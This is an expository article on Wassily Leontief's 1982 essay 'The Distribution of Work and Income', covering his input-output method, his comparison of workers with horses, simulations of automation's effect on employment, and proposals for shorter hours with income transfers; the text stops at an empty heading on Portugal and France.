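# Wassily Leontief's 1982 essay "The Distribution of Work and Income"

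## The essay, its author and its moment

*The Distribution of Work and Income* is an essay by the economist Wassily Leontief (1905–1999) about jobs and pay in an economy where computers take over more of the work. Scientific American published it in September 1982 as the last feature of a special issue on the mechanization of work. Leontief expected human labor to stop being the most important input to production. He proposed cutting working hours to spread the remaining work over more people, and supplementing wages with income from outside the labor market. In other texts from those years, he compared workers to the horses that tractors had replaced. Writers on automation still quote that comparison, but they disagree about when he made it.

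### Leontief and input-output analysis

Leontief studied in Leningrad and Berlin, came to the United States in 1931 and soon joined Harvard as an instructor. By 1973, when Robert Dorfman surveyed his career in *Wassily Leontief's Contribution to Economics*, Leontief held a named chair there and had served as president of the American Economic Association. That year he won the Nobel prize in economics for developing the input-output method and applying it to important economic problems. Two years later he moved to New York University, where he founded and directed an institute for economic analysis. He was 77 when the 1982 essay came out.

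Input-output analysis describes an economy with a table of what each industry buys from every other. Leontief (1951), in *Input-Output Economics*, explained it in the same magazine three decades before the essay. Each industry has a row showing where its output goes and a column showing what it bought to produce that output. Dividing each purchase by the buying industry's total output gives a coefficient, such as the amount of glass that goes into $1,000 worth of cars. Leontief's central idea was that these ratios reflect technology and settled custom, so an economist can measure them in one year and use them to estimate what another year's output will require.

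Two industries are enough to see how it works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar's worth of cars takes 25 cents' worth of glass, and that a dollar's worth of glass takes 20 cents' worth of vehicles, because glassmakers need trucks. Households want $95 million worth of cars. Those cars need $23.75 million of glass. That glass needs $4.75 million of vehicles, which need another $1.19 million of glass, and so on in ever smaller rounds. Writing C for the output of cars and G for the output of glass, in millions of dollars, the whole chain comes down to two equations:

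C = 95 + 0.20 G

G = 0.25 C

The solution is C = 100 and G = 25. The carmakers have to produce $100 million worth of vehicles for households to get $95 million.

Another set of ratios, the labor coefficients, gives the hours of work each industry needs for one unit of its output. If $1,000 of cars takes 10 hours and $1,000 of glass takes 20, the example economy needs 1 million hours in car plants and 500,000 in glassworks. If a new furnace then halves the labor coefficient in glass, households get the same cars, but total work falls from 1.5 million hours to 1.25 million. An economist can trace the effects of labor-saving machinery through hundreds of industries this way, including industries that never bought the machine. But the calculation takes household demand as given. It shows how many hours a fixed set of goods requires, not whether people will spend their savings from cheaper cars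 on other things that take work to make. Much of the later dispute over Leontief's forecast is about whether they will.

Leontief's input-output method had already been tested in practice. In 1945 government economists used a table of 1939 ratios to estimate that the country would need at least 98 million tons of steel in 1950 at full employment. Some industry spokesmen disputed the need for so much, but in 1950 the mills produced 96.8 million tons, running at the limit of their capacity. Most economists use such tables with caution, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Leontief himself acknowledged in 1951 that technical progress and changes in taste alter the ratios. The method also required a lot of computation for its day, and a general solution for 42 sectors took 56 hours on Harvard's Mark II computer. Leontief had therefore depended on computers long before he warned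 about their effect on other people's work.

### The special issue

*Scientific American* carried eight features on mechanization in Volume 247, Issue 3 (1982). Eli Ginzberg introduced them in "The Mechanization of Work", where he described mechanization as an industrial revolution still under way after two centuries. He wrote that it had by then displaced two-thirds of the United States labor force from the production of goods. Six articles on particular kinds of work followed.

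Wayne Rasmussen, writing on agriculture, had the longest history to cover. About 70 percent of the American labor force worked on farms at the beginning of the 19th century. By 1982, 3 percent fed the country and produced a large surplus for export. Robert Marovelli and John Karhnak wrote that the 1 percent of the labor force working in mining met more than 80 percent of the economy's mineral needs. Thomas Gunn, writing on design and manufacturing, expected greater changes from technology for designing products and planning their manufacture than from further machinery on the factory floor. Martin Ernst covered commerce, which included finance, transport, distribution and communication, and Vincent Giuliano covered office work. Joan Wallach Scott's article on women's work dealt more with the kind of jobs women held than with the number. She argued that low pay and occupational segregation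 had marked women's work when mechanization began and still did.

Leontief's essay came last and took up the question the series raised of who would get the work and the income. The publisher W. H. Freeman reissued all eight articles the same year as a book, *The Mechanization of Work*.

Elsewhere in the issue, Ernst found that mechanized services called for workers with ever more education, and Giuliano thought that a shift from paper to electronics could improve job satisfaction as well as productivity. The economics blog Conversable Economist, which has reprinted long passages of Leontief's essay, is therefore a little too gloomy when it describes the other articles as accounts of how mechanization was costing American jobs. The articles before Leontief's contain a good deal of evidence that machines change work, whereas he thought machines would make labor less important altogether.

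### The thesis

Leontief argued in the 1982 essay that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, but electronic machines were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as in factories. Computers were moving from simple to increasingly complex mental tasks, so past experience was a poor guide. Labor had always been the principal factor of production, but he saw "reasons to believe human labor will not retain this status". Workers who lose their wages also stop buying, so the damage could spread to the rest of the economy. A shrinking work week had eased the problem in the past, but it had stopped shrinking after the 1940s. He wanted public policy to distribute both work and income fairly without holding back technical progress, even indirectly.

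Leontief feared technological unemployment, the loss of work because machines do what people were paid to do. John Maynard Keynes had used the term in 1930. In the articles of 1979 and 1983 discussed below, Leontief called this unemployment voluntary when workers take the loss as shorter hours and involuntary when they lose their jobs. By this definition, a family that takes part of a pay rise as a free Saturday is partly, and voluntarily, unemployed. He worried that voluntary unemployment had stopped growing and that involuntary unemployment would take its place.

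### Unemployment in 1982

The essay came out at a very receptive time. American unemployment rose above 10 percent in September 1982, the month of publication, and stayed there through June 1983. Rates varied widely across the country. When the national rate was 10.2 percent, Time's *The New Economy* put Michigan at 14.9 percent and Ohio at 13, while high-tech companies were creating local booms elsewhere.

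Leontief had in mind an older trend, a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next, and the official figures for the years he had seen support this. At the end of the long expansion of the 1960s, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1984), the unemployment rate was 3.6 percent. At the end of each of the next three expansions, it was more than a percentage point higher than at the end of the one before, and it reached 7.4 percent in the third quarter of 1981. Because these figures come from the best point in each cycle, recessions alone cannot explain the increase.

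Machines were only one possible cause, however. The Bureau's economists noted that the debate had given a lot of attention to the number of young people and women entering the labor force during the 1970s. Unemployment also rose from 7.4 percent to more than 10 percent in about a year, as the economy went from the peak of an expansion into a recession, and office computers could not have spread that fast. The unemployment rate that made the essay look timely was largely cyclical, and Leontief himself had separated temporary cyclical unemployment from the slow structural kind in his 1979 writing on the subject.

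### What Leontief wrote about horses, and when

Leontief wrote repeatedly about machines and employment over three decades and freely reused his own material, so later writers have confused the texts with one another.

The earliest of them is "Machines and Man", the last article in Scientific American's 1952 special issue on automatic control (volume 187, issue 3), which appeared thirty years to the month before the essay. In its summary of the article, the magazine asks whether industry can afford automatic control systems and whether they will cause widespread technological unemployment. The summary doesn't mention horses. The full article is behind the magazine's login, so it is unclear whether Leontief mentions them there.

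Leontief was writing about horses by 1979 at the latest. That year he testified before the Joint Economic Committee of Congress, and he turned the testimony into an article for the journal Challenge, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979). The article uses horses twice, first to criticize a statistic. Official publications measure labor productivity by dividing output by the number of workers or hours, and Leontief applied the same calculation to farm animals. Suppose, for illustration, that a region with a constant harvest of 1,000 tons goes from 100 horses and one tractor to ten horses and 20 tractors. Output per horse rises from 10 tons to 100, while output per tractor falls from 1,000 tons to 50. By the official measure, horses have become ten times as productive and tractors one-twentieth as productive, although farmers are getting rid of the horses because tractors do the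 job more cheaply. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that employers need workers more.

In the second mention, later in the 1979 article, Leontief instead argued that people could avoid the horse's fate. The market would no longer bring shorter hours by itself, he wrote, but "human beings are not horses": they can reason, and in a democracy they can vote.

In the passages of the 1982 essay that Conversable Economist reprints, horses appear only as farm equipment. Leontief described a prosperous Iowa farm of fifty years earlier, where the family worked from early morning until late at night with a team of horses and possibly a tractor. By 1982 the farm was fully mechanized, and the family worked much less and lived much better because it owned the machines and collected the income they earned. The example, part of his case for income policy, shows people gaining from machines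 they own rather than being replaced by them as horses were.

Leontief may well have compared workers with horses elsewhere in the essay too, but the reprinted passages do not settle the matter and the full text is available only for purchase. He carried over other material from the 1979 article, such as the fall in the manufacturing work week since 1870 and the appeal for a fair distribution that would not obstruct technology, so he could have reused the horse comparison as well. But the writers cited here who quote it all credit it to some other year. Until someone checks the printed pages, there is not enough evidence to attribute the comparison to the 1982 essay.

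The direct comparison between workers and horses appears in two texts from 1983. In a short piece for the newsletter Bottom Line Personal, dated April 30, Leontief wrote that tractors, cars and trucks had made horses unnecessary, and that a farmer could not put off the change by feeding the animals fewer oats. He added that this caused no political trouble, since "horses don't vote", but that a solution would be harder to find for people.

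The longer version is a chapter in a National Academy of Engineering volume, *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says Leontief was the keynote speaker at the symposium of the same name. The National Academies' website lists the chapter as "National Perspective: The Definition of Problems and Opportunities", directly after a two-page introduction, and the blog Fabius Maximus has reposted the text with its own headings and emphasis. In this chapter Leontief wrote the famous sentence that the human role "as the most important factor of production is bound to diminish", just as tractors first diminished and then eliminated the role of horses in agriculture. This is firmer than the essay, where he had only "reasons to believe" that labor would lose its rank.

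Leontief continued comparing workers to horses through the rest of the chapter. He argued that displaced workers, like displaced horses, cannot count on finding jobs in another industry, and that wage cuts only delay their replacement by machines, as smaller oat rations would have done for horses. He also imagined horses that could vote and join the Republican or Democratic Party, and a Congress that kept 20 million of them at pasture and charged the cost to the military budget.

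The attribution to 1983 is solid. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2015 article *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* gives that year and quotes the sentence in the same words, with some cuts. The research database For Work / Against Work places the sentence on page 3 of Leontief (1983), which fits a chapter that follows a two-page introduction. However, the database's wording differs ("man's role" instead of "the role of humans") and reads like a paraphrase or a translation back into English.

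The evidence for other dates is weaker. Porter's (2016) New York Times column, *Jobs threatened by machines*, placed the remark 35 years earlier, in about 1981, but the oat rations it mentions match the 1983 texts. A LessWrong forum post, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, dates the comparison to 1966 without giving a source. Leontief did write about automation around then, in a New York Review of Books piece on a federal commission's report, and that piece may be the source of the date.

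## Leontief's case that labor would lose its leading role

### From muscle to mind

Two centuries of mechanization had left workers much better paid, so Leontief had to explain why the next machines would make them less important. His fullest explanation is in the 1983 chapter that Fabius Maximus reposted. Steam engines and later machines took over physical effort, but people still had to guide them, which required more mental skill as the machines became more powerful and complex. Employers competed for workers with that skill, and real wages rose.

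Leontief argued that computers replace mental work as engines replaced physical work. They can also perform operations that no human mind could manage, just as a bulldozer can move earth that no gang of laborers could. In 1983 he offered a rough test of which jobs were exposed, saying that a machine can in principle replace any worker who carries out specific instructions. The test covers clerks as well as assembly-line workers, and Leontief thought electronics was replacing mental work in services even faster than in the old smokestack industries.

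After the first industrial revolution, workers could move into mental work, but Leontief did not see where most of them could go after the second. Only creative imagination seemed irreplaceable to him, and he added that society recognizes it in only a relatively few outstanding people. He expected everyone else's imagination to matter mainly in private life.

If he was right, the competition that had pushed wages up would begin to push them down. He also expected a fall in the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Readers can check those predictions against later figures, but the premise is harder to check because it depends on how many jobs consist of following instructions, which the essay doesn't estimate.

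Leontief also expected that automation would tend to bring textiles and simple electronics back to the rich countries. These industries had moved to poorer countries because wages were low there, and automation would make wages a smaller share of costs. In an invented example, wages make up 40 percent of the cost of an American shirt and a foreign factory pays a quarter of the American wage, so the foreign shirt costs 30 percent less. Once automation has cut wages to 4 percent of the cost, the same gap in pay saves only 3 percent, and the cost of shipping could cancel that saving.

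### Oats and wages

The horse comparison is an argument about wages. If machines make labor less valuable, workers can in theory keep their jobs by accepting less pay. Leontief granted this in 1979, when he wrote that technological unemployment would not exist if workers agreed to lower and lower wages, but he doubted that wages could fall far enough for long enough.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Plowing an acre with horses costs $10 if they get full rations and $6 if they get the least feed they can work on. A tractor costs $12 an acre at first, but better engines cut that by 5 percent a year. After four years, the tractor is cheaper than horses on full rations. A farmer who cuts the oats to the minimum can keep the horses for about ten years longer. By the fourteenth year, however, the tractor costs less than $6 an acre, and the farmer can't cut the feed any further.

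Wages, too, can fall only so far, and in 1983 Leontief called the limits narrow and "very sensitive indeed". He had made a similar point in 1979. A drastic general wage cut, he wrote, would delay labor-saving technology for a time, but the trend would resume unless the government put up special barriers against it. In many operations even very cheap labor could not compete with the machines. He thought that even a principled libertarian might hesitate to let workers bid against one another under that pressure.

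So his claim is compatible with ordinary supply and demand. There may always be some wage at which everyone finds work, but it could be too low to live on. His argument holds only if machines keep improving at every job a displaced worker might take. Horses had few other uses once tractors and trucks could pull more cheaply, whereas people can do many other jobs. Leontief's answer was that no theorem guarantees them a place elsewhere. This is correct, but it shows only that people could be displaced as horses were.

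### The last telephone operator

Official statistics seemed to be evidence against Leontief's view, since output per worker kept rising. He replied with a calculation in which output per horse rises as horses disappear, and he applied it to telephone operators as well. In 1979 he wrote that a million long-distance calls had required several thousand operators thirty years earlier, several hundred a decade later, and a few dozen by the time he was writing.

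The 1983 version follows a single telephone exchange that starts with 1,500 operators and handles a constant number of calls. Suppose that number is 3 million a year, a figure Leontief did not give. Each operator then handles 2,000 calls a year. When new switchboards have reduced the staff to 150, each handles 20,000. The last remaining operator handles all 3 million, and once the exchange employs nobody, labor productivity becomes infinite. The example supports his point about the statistic, but it keeps the number of calls fixed, and cheaper calls could lead people to make many more.

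### Investment and services

Leontief also considered two reasons for thinking that new jobs would replace the old ones, the first of which was investment. In the 1979 article he estimated that creating one additional job had cost perhaps $10,000 twenty years earlier, cost $20,000 at the time and would easily cost $50,000 twenty years later, even with inflation under control. At those costs, $1 billion of investment creates 100,000 jobs in the first period, 50,000 in the second and 20,000 in the third. Investment also brings in labor-saving machines, so a country that invests faster also displaces workers faster.

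Leontief's best illustration was a new copper smelter that a member of his research team had visited. It cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty men per shift. If it ran three shifts, it cost at least $3 million per operating job. A smelter is an extreme case, though, and the figure leaves out the people who built the plant or made its equipment. Input-output analysis is designed to count those people, so it is odd that Leontief did not mention them.

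Leontief had made the point more generally in a 1978 article, which Bartlett (1984) quotes in *Is Industrial Innovation Destroying Jobs?*. He imagined that operators would soon handle 10 million calls each instead of 1,000, and asked how fast the economy would have to grow to keep the number of operators from falling. The investment needed for that growth might leave very little for people to consume, he wrote, and society would end up like a miser who goes without necessities while saving more and more.

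The other reason for optimism was the growth of services, which Leontief accepted as real and called a "lateral shift". As incomes rise, people spend a larger share on services and a smaller share on food, clothing and appliances. Firms also pay outside specialists for services they used to provide for themselves. In the 1983 chapter he explained that both changes would happen without new technology, and that they hid the effect of computers because employment figures showed only the net result of the shift adding service jobs and computers removing them.

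Leontief argued that the shift to services has to slow down after they reach 60, 70 or even 90 percent of total output. The arithmetic supports him, since a sector that goes from 60 to 90 percent of the economy increases its share by half, but from 90 percent the share can grow by only another ninth. After that, computerization would keep reducing the work in each service, with no further shift to offset the loss. In the 1983 newsletter that Conversable Economist quotes, he pointed to banks and secretarial offices as places where computerization had already begun to reduce work.

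However, even if the share of services stops rising at 90 percent, people can buy more services every year as long as the whole economy keeps growing. Employment will fall only if output per hour grows faster than total demand, and Leontief's argument about shares does not show that it will.

### The Austrian simulation

Leontief knew that his argument needed numbers, and in the 1982 essay he complained that the press was full of speculation about robots while only Austria had systematically assessed what labor-saving technology would do to a modern economy. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori report in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (1987) that he considered the Austrian model the best available for projecting American conditions as well. They describe the Austrian assessment as the first attempt to estimate the economic effects of microelectronics with an input-output model.

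Dell'Mour, Fleissner and Sint (1982) explain how it worked in *Microelectronics and Unemployment in Austria*. Its core was an input-output table with labor coefficients. Because the table alone could not show whether buyers could afford the goods, a second model estimated final demand, which is what households, governments, investors and foreign customers buy. A third part estimated how new equipment would change the coefficients and demand.

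For the labor coefficient they used a short formula:

change in q = −q × s × v × (1 − 1/p)

Here q is the labor coefficient, and s is the share of employees whose work the new equipment could affect. The degree of diffusion, v, runs from 0, when nobody has adopted the equipment, to 1, when every workplace that could use it does. A worker becomes p times more productive with it.

Suppose a hypothetical industry needs 20 hours of labor per unit of output and has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom are typists, so s is 0.3. Word processors double a typist's output, and half the typing is now done on them. The labor coefficient falls by 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.5 hours, to 18.5. For the same output, 75 typists now do the work of 150, so the industry needs 75 fewer employees, a reduction of 7.5 percent. A rise of about 8 percent in sales would restore all 75 jobs.

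The inputs were weak. The shares came from the 1971 census. The productivity gains came partly from questionnaires to 200 firms and partly from international figures, especially those of trade union institutes, and Dell'Mour and colleagues called them very rough. They ran three scenarios matched to Austria's main economic interest groups.

| Scenario | Working week in 1990 | Spread of microelectronics | Source of equipment | Unemployment |
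|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational | 40 hours | Accelerated | Imported | Above 10 percent in 1985 |
| Trade union | 35 hours | Slower | Imported | About 7 percent in 1985 |
| National | 35 hours | Slower | Made in Austria, except chips | No increase from microelectronics |

In the multinational scenario, microelectronics added 166,000 unemployed to a base of 220,000 in 1990, bringing unemployment to about 11 percent of a labor force of 3.4 million. People in the lowest schooling category had held about nine-tenths of the lost jobs, while jobs for university graduates increased slightly and the average net wage rose by 6 percent.

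Austria's actual unemployment rate stayed far below 10 percent. The Eurostat-definition series on DBnomics, a site that collects official statistics, puts it at 1.9 percent in 1980, 3.8 percent in 1985 and 3.9 percent in 1987. For 1990, HistorySaid's *Austria Unemployment Rate 1990s* gives 2.7 percent and credits the World Bank. The drop between 1987 and 1990 may come partly from different ways of counting in the two series.

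The multinational scenario described what would happen under conditions that Austria may never have met, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The base figure of 220,000 unemployed, over 6 percent of the labor force, counts more heavily against the model. The model produced that figure before it added any effect of microelectronics, so it was too pessimistic about the Austrian economy in general, and the error is little evidence about the effect of computers.

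Comparing the scenarios is more useful, although it does not isolate the effect of shorter hours. The trade union scenario both cut the working week and slowed the adoption of the technology, so either change could explain the lower unemployment. Making the equipment domestically removed the extra unemployment. In another run, a 5 percent increase in exports reduced the unemployment added by microelectronics in 1990 from 166,000 people to 33,000. Much of the extra unemployment in the multinational scenario therefore came from a small country buying all its new machines abroad, so that scenario is a poor guide to a country with a large computer industry.

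### The American model and Bartlett's objection

Leontief then built a model of the American economy with Faye Duchin, also of New York University. They circulated a draft in 1983 and published the book, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, three years later. Their model covered 53 occupations and the use of computers, robots, computer-controlled machine tools, and electronic equipment for offices and schools. They found that these technologies would save about 10 percent of labor over twenty years, compared with producing the same goods by the old methods. Leontief and Duchin (1986) concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly to the new technologies.

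Bartlett, a former executive director of the congressional committee that had heard Leontief's testimony in 1979, seized on the draft. He called it the only major effort to project automation's effect on employment while accounting for the links among industries, and said it had found no significant problem. To him, this seemed to contradict Leontief's 1982 essay. Perhaps it proved, he wrote, that the deeper one looks into the idea that automation creates unemployment, the less likely one is to believe it.

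He was right about the size of the effect. A saving of 10 percent in twenty years is about half a percent a year, and the country could absorb all of it by cutting about four hours from a 42-hour week. That fits Leontief's proposal for shorter hours well, but it gives little support to his 1979 fear that involuntary unemployment was about to turn "virulent". Leontief could still reply that twenty years was too short a test, since his sentence about labor losing its status gave no date.

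Leontief and Duchin largely assumed that there would be no unemployment, so its absence from their results can't be cited as a finding. Hunt and Hunt (1986) described the model's four scenarios in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*. The first assumed no further automation after 1980, the second slower adoption of computers, and the third faster adoption. All three used government projections of demand growth and required more workers than the country was likely to have. In the fourth, Leontief and Duchin reduced demand until the number of jobs matched the expected labor force.

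The other three scenarios showed a labor shortage because Leontief and Duchin, who wanted to isolate the effect of computers, allowed no other source of productivity growth. As demand for food grew, the model could meet it only with more farm workers, and even in the fourth scenario their number rose by nearly 46 percent between 1982 and 1995. Hunt and Hunt remark that no one really predicts such an increase. Ordinary technical progress on farms and elsewhere would have reduced the demand for labor well below the model's figures.

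The model did project a large change in the kind of work people would do. In the fourth scenario, total employment grew by 34 percent from 1982 to 1995, while clerical jobs fell by 1.4 percent and jobs for office machine operators by 72 percent. The clerical result depended on Leontief and Duchin's bold assumptions that word processing would save 80 percent of a typist's labor, that 70 percent of typists would have it by 1990, and that it would create no lasting extra work such as additional drafts. Hunt and Hunt considered these assumptions much too optimistic about the technology and found no persuasive evidence that clerical jobs would decline significantly.

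Ayres and colleagues point out that neither the Austrian nor the American model allowed for the extra demand that might follow when automation lowers costs and prices. Hunt and Hunt make the same criticism of the American model and add that new technology can create products nobody had thought of. Leaving this out makes automation look worse for employment, which works against Bartlett's side of the argument. Leaving out other productivity growth makes the outlook for jobs look better, and the models cannot be used to tell which omission matters more. Bartlett could fairly say that Leontief's own numbers did not support the alarm in the essay, but they do not show that the alarm was mistaken.

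## How he proposed to share work and income

### Starving in Paradise

Leontief explained the problem with a parable, in a passage of the 1982 essay that Conversable Economist reprints. Adam and Eve lived well in Paradise without working, but after their expulsion they and their descendants had to work from dawn to dusk. He saw the technical progress of the previous 200 years as a slow return to Paradise. But if people suddenly got there and machines provided every good and service, nobody would have a job, so nobody would earn a wage. He wrote that "everyone would starve in Paradise" until someone devised new income policies.

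In the parable, food is plentiful, and people go hungry only because they have no way to get it without wages. The problem also begins long before all jobs disappear, because a worker who loses half their hours loses half their pay.

In the past, shorter hours had eased the problem. Leontief gave the average week in American manufacturing as 67 hours in 1870 and a little under 42 by the mid-1940s, a fall of about an hour every three years. At that pace the week would have been down to about 30 hours when the essay came out. Instead it had stopped falling. In the 1979 article, Leontief put the normal week in 1977 at 41.8 hours, even after allowing for longer vacations. (The 1983 chapter, which is about the country as a whole, has the week falling from over 70 hours a century earlier to 42 by the start of the Second World War.)

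Leontief thought families would probably have kept taking part of their raises as free time if real wages had risen even faster after the war. He acknowledged that real wages did keep rising, but he didn't say how much faster they would have had to rise.

The standstill in manufacturing hours has continued. Production workers in manufacturing averaged 41.6 hours a week in April 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Average Weekly Hours of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Manufacturing*, 2026), although this figure counts paid hours, while Leontief's 1977 figure allowed for vacations. The week is shorter in the private sector as a whole, partly because of part-time jobs, and has fallen only a little since the essay. Production and nonsupervisory workers there averaged 35.2 hours in 1980 (Economic Report of the President, *Hours and earnings in private nonagricultural industries, 1980–2025*,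 2026) and 33.8 in May 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Average Weekly Hours of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Total Private*, 2026). All private employees, including managers, averaged 34.4 hours in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Average Weekly Hours of All Employees, Total Private*, 2026).

### Shorter hours at the same hourly wage

Leontief's remedy combined work sharing with income policy. The 1983 chapter on Fabius Maximus gives the fullest list of ways to share work: a shorter day, fewer workdays in the week, longer vacations, earlier retirement, and longer schooling so that young people start work later. To keep incomes up, he wanted to supplement wages with public transfers. He pointed out that the United States already had such policies in Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare.

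Unions usually want employers to raise hourly pay when hours fall, so that the weekly paycheck stays the same. In 1983 Leontief called this "obviously counterproductive", because it would make employers bring in labor-saving machines even faster. In an invented example, a worker earns $10 an hour for a 40-hour week and costs the employer another $45 a week in training and other expenses that don't depend on hours. The week then falls to 32 hours, and the worker's income is to stay at $400.

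| | Hourly wage | Employer's full cost per hour | Worker's weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour week | $10.00 | $11.13 | $400 in wages |
| 32 hours, hourly pay raised | $12.50 | $13.91 | $400 in wages |
| 32 hours, with a transfer | $10.00 | $11.41 | $320 in wages, $80 from the state |

Suppose a machine can do the same work for $12 an hour. The employer would buy it only in the second case. Leontief wanted employers to still be able to tell from the price of labor when a machine was cheaper. The transfer barely changes that price, which rises slightly because the employer spreads the fixed $45 over fewer hours. In *Reduction of Working Time*, a review of the German debate, Börsch-Supan (2002) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that such fixed costs make up 10 percent of labor costs, about the share in this example.

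In 1982 Leontief wrote that the $80 would come from "other income shares", which would include the income of capital owners. This is awkward because in 1979 he had rejected raising real wages until workers chose shorter hours by themselves. He thought labor would need so large a share of national income that investment and growth would suffer. A large transfer out of profits might have the same effect, and neither the 1979 article nor the 1983 chapter explains why it would not.

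The existing programs were also an imperfect model for Leontief's plan, since many of them paid people who had no work. In 1979 he wanted to redesign them to narrow the gap between people with full-time jobs and people with none. He mentioned the European practice of paying supplementary benefits to employees on short hours, which is much closer to what his plan needed.

Leontief rejected two other remedies in the 1979 article. He thought general wage cuts, which some free-market economists hoped to bring about by weakening unions and trimming unemployment benefits, would only delay the adoption of machines. Others wanted the government to favor production methods that used more labor. Leontief called this "Luddite medicine", after the English workers who had smashed knitting machines, and thought losing technical progress would do more harm than the unemployment.

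He also expected the change in habits to be hard. In 1983 he wrote that the Puritan work ethic would have to give way. To those who doubted that ordinary people could cope with so much free time, he replied that idleness did not seem to have demoralized the upper classes of Victorian England, some of whom hunted while others wrote great poetry.

### The Iowa farm and its neighbors

Leontief's example of a successful income transfer was an Iowa farm family that owned the machines that took over its work. Around 1930 the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week, and nearly all its income was in effect wages, with a small profit on a few simple tools. By 1982 its wage income, figured at the going hourly rate, was probably not much higher and perhaps lower, but the income from its machinery more than made up for that.

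Leontief invented figures for the family, at constant prices. It first works 80 hours a week at $5 an hour and earns $20 from its tools, for a total of $420. Fifty years later it works 45 hours at $8, earning $360 in wages and $500 from its equipment, for a total of $860. Its wages have fallen by a tenth, but its total income has more than doubled. No taxes or transfers were needed because the same family received both the wages and the income from the equipment, and Leontief called the change "smooth and practically painless". He thought technology affected the rest of the economy in essentially the same way, and that working hours and income should adjust there as they had for the family.

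Timothy Taylor, the economist who writes Conversable Economist, objects that Leontief picked a family that was still farming. Agriculture employed 25 to 30 percent of American workers around 1930 and only 2 or 3 percent in 1982. About 90 percent of the family's neighbors had left farming, a shift Taylor considers extraordinarily disruptive.

The objection is correct, and it shows that "painless" is the wrong word, but it does less to weaken the case for income policy. The families who left received none of the income from the machines that replaced them and had to live on whatever wages they could find elsewhere. A clerk whose employer buys a word processor is in the same position, since the clerk doesn't own the machine. Once the families who left are included, the example suggests that capital income reaches displaced workers only if they own some of the capital or somebody transfers the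 income to them, which was what Leontief wanted the government to arrange.

### Who would negotiate it

To do this, Leontief called in the 1982 essay for "close and systematic cooperation between management and labor" with government support. According to Taylor, he favored the German and Austrian model, which he had described in 1979. In large German corporations, shareholders chose half the board and labor chose the other half. Most of the labor directors came from the company's own workforce, and a few represented the national union movement. Unions and employers' organizations negotiated wages nationally. In Austria, the government took a larger part in the wage talks and brought projections of the economy for some years ahead, made with Leontief's input-output method.

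In 1979, however, he was explaining why the two countries had so little inflation and did not discuss whether joint boards would share out work well. He also thought the United States, with its different history, would need its own institutions.

Taylor sees a conflict between this cooperation and Leontief's condition that policy should not obstruct technical progress "even indirectly". New technology often disrupts existing firms, so an alliance between government and those firms' managers and workers is unlikely to welcome it. Taylor would address inequality directly, through higher taxes on high incomes, subsidies to low-paid workers, and public spending in areas such as schools, retraining and transportation. Much of this is income policy in Leontief's sense, so the two disagree mainly about who should run it.

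### Whether Americans wanted the time

Work sharing also depends on people accepting more leisure, and Bartlett argued in 1984 that American workers had shown they preferred money. Output per person grew by 2.1 percent a year between 1947 and 1981, while average weekly hours fell by 0.4 percent a year. He calculated that hours could have fallen by 2.6 percent a year if workers had taken all the gains in productivity as free time. Over those 34 years, that rate would have cut a 40-hour week to about 16 hours, while the actual rate would have cut it to about 35.

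Bartlett found that people had taken their leisure at the end of life instead. The share of Americans aged 65 and over in the labor force fell from 27 percent in 1948 to 11.9 percent in 1982. He used this against Leontief's call for a shorter week, but Leontief had also suggested a shorter "labor life" in 1979 and earlier retirement in 1983. Bartlett's figures show that Americans were already doing that part of what Leontief proposed.

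A 1989 survey supports Bartlett on the length of the workweek. The labor economist Jennifer Hunt reports in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing* (1998) that 33 percent of American workers wanted more hours for more pay and only 6 percent wanted fewer hours for less. Among Germans, who already worked less, the figures were 13.5 and 10.1 percent. But respondents could choose shorter hours only with a smaller income. Leontief proposed to make up the lost income, and many of the people who wanted more hours might have accepted fewer on those terms.

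The standstill was also largely American. According to Hunt, annual hours per worker in the United States were the same in 1996 as in 1960, while in every other country she compared except Australia they had fallen by at least 10 percent over the period for which data were available. Hours of work per American adult rose by more than 10 percent because more women took jobs. Elsewhere, unions and governments had deliberately cut hours, in several cases to create jobs.

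### Germany's shorter week

West German unions provided the first large test of shorter hours. After a long strike in 1984, the metalworkers' union IG Metall won a cut in the working week from 40 hours to 38.5, starting in 1985. The union's stated aim was to reduce unemployment. The metalworkers' week fell to 37 hours by 1989 and 35 by 1995, and many other industries followed with smaller cuts. A German government report credited shorter hours with about a third of the 3.2 million jobs the country gained between 1983 and 1992.

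Such a claim is hard to check with national figures, because many other things changed in the same years. Hunt (1996), in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?*, therefore compared 201 manufacturing industries that had cut hours by different amounts and at different times, allowing for changes in their sales. She also used a survey that followed individual workers from year to year. She found that from 1984 to 1989, each hour taken off the standard week raised the employment of hourly workers by 0.3 to 0.7 percent. An hour is 2.5 percent of a 40-hour week, so replacing the lost time would have required about 2.6 percent more workers. Employers replaced between an eighth and a quarter of it, and total hours of work fell by 2 to 3 percent.

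Her results for 1990 to 1994 were worse. *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (Hunt 1999), the published version of the study, concludes that work sharing "may have reduced employment" over the whole decade. In the 1998 article, she called her estimate of the size of the decline imprecise. Börsch-Supan, reviewing the German research, also found little or no gain in jobs, though he considered the extra leisure an important social achievement.

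Hunt found that hourly wages rose by 2 to 2.4 percent for each hour cut, almost enough to keep monthly earnings the same. The German unions had chosen to cut hours at full pay, a method Leontief called counterproductive in 1983. Their experience is therefore evidence against that method, but much weaker evidence about his own plan.

### Portugal and France

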